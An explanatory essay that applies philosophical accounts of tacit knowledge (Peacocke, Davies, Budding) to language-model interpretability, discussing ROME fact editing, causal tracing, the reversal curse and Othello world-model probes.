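It may be possible to find out what information a network uses without knowing which algorithm it runs. When Llama calculates which month is six months after August, it appears to treat August as 8, although nobody has found out how it then turns 14 into February. Many algorithms could use the information that August is the eighth month. If the model represented August as the ninth month, all of them would be off by one month on every question about August. Peacocke's level 1.5 describes the information that these algorithms share.

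Peacocke wrote about people, not trained networks. Budding comes closest to applying the idea to language models, but builds on Davies's three conditions for tacit knowledge and cites neither Peacocke nor Marr. The link to level 1.5 is therefore an inference. If one internal state helps produce every answer that depends on a fact, and changing what the state represents changes all those answers to match, it seems fair to say that the network draws on that fact. This is a small step because Davies and Peacocke were both trying to say what distinguishes Ben, who understands sentences through their words, from Ann, who has a separate entry for each sentence.

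### Similar patterns instead of identical ones

Budding imagines a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It might have one mechanism that helps produce "Paris" in every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and another that helps produce "Berlin" in every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate. Or it might have memorized each sentence separately, as Ann would. Only in the first case would the network have tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is.

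Davies doubted that networks with distributed representations could meet his condition of syntactic structure, because their pattern of activity for a word varies with the words around it. Budding replies that the patterns need only be similar. This weaker condition requires the model to place inputs with similar meanings close together, so that the same mechanism can respond to them. A language model, for example, begins by turning each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

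Close embeddings can't be enough to make a network treat two inputs alike. The embeddings for the Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are probably quite close, since people write similar things about famous landmarks, but the network has to give different answers for them. Whether it treats two similar inputs alike depends on the weights in later layers. Budding acknowledges that the evidence for shared processing is indirect and comes from experiments in which researchers edited facts, so the argument depends heavily on those experiments.

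### Editing a fact

The main experiment is by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They mostly studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, which is tiny by the standards of 2026. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", it should predict "Seattle". To find out which activations this depends on, they ran the model three times:

- In the first run, they recorded all its activations.
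- In the second, they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer.
- In the third, they kept the noise but restored one set of activations from the first run, to see how far the right answer recovered.

This method is called *causal tracing*. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring layer 15's output at the last token of the subject's name raised it by 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, had a much larger effect than the attention layers.

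Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name. Each of these layers produces a pattern of activations, k, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights, W. They treated W as a memory in which k is the key and the product Wk is the value stored under it. To make the model output "Paris" as the location of the Space Needle, they needed a key k\* for the Space Needle and a value v\* that would lead later layers to produce that output. They could then alter W so that it returned v\* for k\*.

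They called the method ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. For any key k, the edited layer returns

Wk + (v\* − Wk\*) × s(k), where s(k) = (u · k)/(u · k\*).

Here u is a version of k\* adjusted for patterns common in ordinary text. When k is k\*, s(k) is 1 and the layer returns exactly v\*. If the same name appears in a different context and s(k) is 0.9, the output changes nine-tenths as much. For an unrelated subject, s(k) should be close to zero.

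The formula helps Budding's case because it shows how one change can affect many patterns that are similar but not identical. The key for a name varies with the text before it, which is the variation that worried Davies, so Meng and colleagues averaged the keys from 50 short random openings. But the formula also shows the limits of similarity, because the output for a different landmark with an s(k) of 0.5 would change by half as much, whether or not it should.

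"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests ROME on thousands of false facts and compares it with other ways of changing the model. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and how often it still favoured the old answer for similar subjects, where the answer should not have changed.

| Method | New answer, original wording | New answer, paraphrases | Old answer, similar subjects |
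|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Further training with a limit on how far weights move | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

In one example, an edit to the model changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model then wrote that Curie had collaborated with "a fellow physician" and had invented the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, the same error it had made before the edit.

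Budding takes these results as preliminary evidence that the edited layer acts as a causal common factor, and notes that a perfectly systematic network would score 100% on both paraphrases and similar subjects. The unedited model scored only 78.1% on similar subjects, so the edit lowered that score by less than three points and accounts for little of the shortfall.

The paraphrases are a weaker test than they seem because they always kept the exact wording of the subject. If the text before the name is also the same, the key is identical no matter how the sentence continues. The edit therefore resembles a change to what Ben knows about a name. The paraphrase results don't show that the model would give the Space Needle's new location if asked about "the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair".

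### Where the fact was before

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues asked whether causal tracing finds the best place to edit a fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and edited each one at various layers. Tracing suggested that the model carried many of the facts outside the layers people usually edited, but where it carried a fact made almost no difference to how well the edits worked. The editing method ROME achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and over 96% at every other layer they tried except the last.

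At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had placed there, with a correlation of −0.13. Across all layers, the choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. When the researchers tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing never explained more than about another 3% of the variation.

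Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has gathered at other layers. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They think causal tracing is still informative, but about where a model carries information rather than where someone can best change it.

This matters for Budding's argument because a successful edit may itself create a common factor. Suppose we give Ann a note telling her to read *a* as a name for Harry. All ten sentences containing *a* would change their meaning for her, as they would for Ben, but she would still have a hundred separate entries. An edit that changes every paraphrase shows that later layers can produce all those answers from one piece of information, but not that they did so before the edit.

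Budding accepts that tracing may not reliably find causal common factors, and suggests that some may be spread over several layers. Davies's conditions allow this, since a single mechanism needn't be in one place. But someone who proposes such a mechanism has to show that it works as a unit, for example by disabling it and checking that the model loses the fact in every wording and little else. In a November 2025 thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?*, Budding still calls the evidence preliminary.

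Researchers still use ROME without relying on the reasoning that led to it. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, used it to edit moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, but applied it at the software's default layer without any causal tracing.

### Facts that work in one direction

Meng and colleagues noticed that their edits worked in only one direction. If they changed what the model said about the Space Needle, they had to make a second edit to change what it said about Seattle's iconic landmark. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues found the same one-way pattern in how models learn.

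"The Reversal Curse" reports tests of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, after training on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. When a question gave the description and asked for the name, the same order as in training, the model was right 96.7% of the time. When the question gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. For facts learned with the name first, it was right 50.0% of the time in the training order and 0% in the reverse order. When the order was reversed, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

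Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what text GPT-4 was trained on, and later training may have made it avoid revealing information about private individuals. But models without that later training showed the same gap.

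GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact in its prompt, so it could make the inference, but it could not use a fact in its weights the same way. Someone who says that a model draws on the information that A is B therefore has to specify the process, as with Ann's copying mechanism. The process that reads a prompt may use the information in both directions, while the process that recalls facts from the weights uses it in only one.

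Later researchers have reduced the reversal curse by changing the training data, so it is not a fixed limit of language models. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the errors to the order of words in the training text, not to a failure to understand inverse relations, and finds that the errors largely disappear when models see facts in both orders. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success rate from near zero to 50% by changing its training data.

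But a model that answers both questions might store the fact once or twice. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside models for evidence of which it is. They compared ordinary next-token prediction with two methods that hide words and train a model to fill them in. In their simplest test, the training data contained 39,800 statements about invented items. Most facts appeared in both directions, but 200 appeared in only one. Models trained with next-token prediction almost never produced the missing reversals, despite seeing thousands of other facts stated in both directions. Models trained with the other two methods produced nearly all of them.

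The success depended on training the model to predict the item that came first in the original fact. When the researchers never hid that item, accuracy on reversals fell to zero. They then compared the activations for a fact and its reverse and found that the two patterns remained far apart. If the model had a single entry for both, we might expect the patterns to be closer to each other than to those for unrelated facts. A simple probe also failed to find a distinctive step from a fact to its reverse. With one method, that step looked like the step to an unrelated fact, and with the other, like the step to another fact about the same item.

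Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned two entries, one for each direction, though they allow that the two might be linked in a more complicated way. Their evidence comes from observing activations rather than intervening on them. Editing a fact in one direction and checking whether the answer in the other direction changes could test the conclusion. Meng and colleagues' experience suggests that the other answer wouldn't change in a model trained on next-token prediction, but it might in the models that had learned to reverse facts.

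This is compatible with describing networks at level 1.5, but we may have to divide the information more finely than an encyclopedia would. "Given the description, the name is Uriah Hawthorne" is one piece of information, which covers many phrasings, and the link from the name to the description is another.

### A board that nobody described

Networks that play the board game Othello provide better evidence that a network draws on a single body of information. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, which turns it over. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board, and many different sequences of moves can lead to the same position.

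Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to predict legal moves in Othello, using 20 million random games. Each game was a list of squares, one per move, and the training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. The researchers trained another version after removing all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. None of the sequences they tested it on were in its training data, yet its top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time, so memorized games can't explain its success.

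The researchers trained probes to recover the contents of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time, while more complicated probes were wrong as little as 1.7%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the familiar worry that the probe itself might work out the board rather than read it from the activations. We have some reason to doubt this, because the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network.

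Interventions provided stronger evidence. Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe would indicate a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, with an average of 0.06 errors. The network can't have learned what to do on those boards by memorizing games that led to them.

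In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the same network represents discs more simply, as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With those labels, linear probes were right up to 99.6% of the time. The researchers could change which player the network represented as a disc's owner by adding a single direction to the activations, which left an average of only 0.10 errors.

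If the network always worked out the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in earlier layers than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game the moves sometimes appeared first, and that this became more common towards the end. With few empty squares left, the network may be able to use a shortcut. But changing the network's internal board still changed its predictions late in the game, with an average error of 0.112. Nanda and colleagues therefore suggest that the network has more than one circuit for choosing moves.

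Later work has extended these findings and shown their limits. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found similar board features in all of them. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes similar representations in networks trained on other games, including chess. But in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether networks that had learned Othello would use the board for anything else.

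The researchers gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks a little further on a few examples. A network that built on its information about the board should give the same label to any two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.703, and one that had never learned it scored 0.708. The networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained networks to output the board itself, the results often contained mistakes but still had the correct legal moves.

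Vafa and colleagues see this as evidence that the networks haven't learned a general model of the game. It doesn't refute the results of the interventions, which concerned the prediction of moves. Evans expected tacit states to be limited in this way, like the rat's state, which could only lead it to avoid the food. The Othello network seems to draw on information about the board when it predicts moves, but with further training it doesn't readily learn to use that information for other tasks.

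### The same picture from different networks

Philosophers invented Ann and Ben, who agree about every sentence in their small language. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe a modern counterpart, networks that produce the same image but are organized differently inside. They propose that ordinary training tends to produce representations that are *fractured*, with separate copies of information that belongs together, and *entangled*, so that changing one feature also changes others that should be independent of it.

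Two networks could draw the same face using different internal states. One might use a single state for the size of both eyes, so changing that state makes both eyes bigger. The other might have a separate state for each eye, with the left eye's state also affecting the mouth. Nobody could tell from the picture which network drew it. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent for every input we observe and still respond differently to interventions.

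The single state for both eyes resembles Ben's entry for a name. The other network isn't quite like Ann, because when she changes one entry, only one sentence changes, whereas a change in an entangled network can affect unrelated things. The hypothesis therefore suggests a third possibility besides tidy shared states and separate entries, and researchers who edit networks need to look for unintended effects as well as missing ones.

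### Learning, loss and revision in networks

Evans and Davies proposed to tell speakers apart by how they learn, lose and revise what they know. Budding cites both of them in support of using interventions on networks, but matching each kind of evidence to a particular experiment is a further inference:

| Evidence | In Ben's case | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | He understands new combinations of familiar words | Train it on some inputs and test it on others that depend on the same information |
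| Loss | He forgets a word and loses ten sentences | Disable a state (*ablation*) and see which answers go wrong |
| Revision | He corrects one entry and ten sentences change | Edit what a state represents and see which answers change |

Researchers can control learning far better in a network than in a child, because they can choose all of its training data. They can therefore test the network on cases they left out. The Othello network passed such a test when it handled an opening that was missing from its training, while models trained on next-token prediction failed on reversed facts. But success doesn't show what a network has stored. The models that learned to reverse facts could answer new questions, but apparently did so by storing two entries for each fact.

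If disabling some units makes a model lose every fact about Paris, the units may contain those facts, or they may only support the parts that do. Davies illustrated the same problem with the nutrients that keep Ann's memory cells working. Ablation is therefore often more useful for casting doubt on a claim than for confirming one. For example, it cast doubt on the supposed carry in Llama's addition.

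Editing is more informative than damage because it lets researchers make specific predictions. Damage to a supply of nutrients might make Ann forget ten sentences, but it wouldn't make her think that they were all about Harry. Damaging the Othello network might produce illegal moves, but it would be very unlikely to produce exactly the moves that are legal on a different board.

The result also depends on how researchers make the revision. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, the closest counterpart to a speaker who learns that "a" denotes Harry is further training on a single fact. This training changed the network's answers to most paraphrases of the fact, but it also changed many answers about other subjects. Limiting how far the weights could move preserved more of the answers about other subjects, but then only about half the answers to paraphrases changed. ROME did well on both measures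 because its designers built it to change one association and disturb others as little as possible. Its scores therefore partly reflect how well the editing method was designed, and we can't infer the original network's structure directly from them.

### When the algorithm is unknown

Work on the Othello network suggests that researchers can sometimes establish what information a network draws on without establishing its algorithm. Vafa and colleagues mention other work that found an Othello network uses a bag of heuristics, and Nanda and colleagues suspected that several circuits are involved. So it is unclear how the network works out the state of the board or chooses moves from it. But whichever account is right, we can predict what happens when someone changes a disc in the network's representation of the board. The evidence that the network draws on this representation is also better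 than a successful match in a causal abstraction alone would be, because an intervention that adds a single direction can do little of the network's computation itself.

At level 1.5, several explanations can still match the same network. A sufficiently flexible translation can make a network appear to use information it doesn't use, just as it can make the network appear to run an algorithm it doesn't run. And if two possible algorithms draw on different information, we can't settle the description at level 1.5 without ruling out at least one of them. For example, an adding network that stores a carry differs from one that combines remainders in both its algorithm and the information it draws on.

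The evidence on stored facts supports a narrower claim than Budding's example of the Eiffel Tower suggests. Models can use one piece of information to answer many differently worded questions about a named subject, but they often don't use it to answer the reverse question. The editing experiments also don't show that a single state was responsible for the answers before the edit.

Llama's month calculations would make a good test because the predictions are definite. If the model draws on the information that August is the eighth month, then changing the 8 to 9 should change its answer for six months after August from February to March, and for three months after from November to December. Its answers to questions that start from May should stay the same. Researchers could check this without knowing how the model turns a number back into a month.
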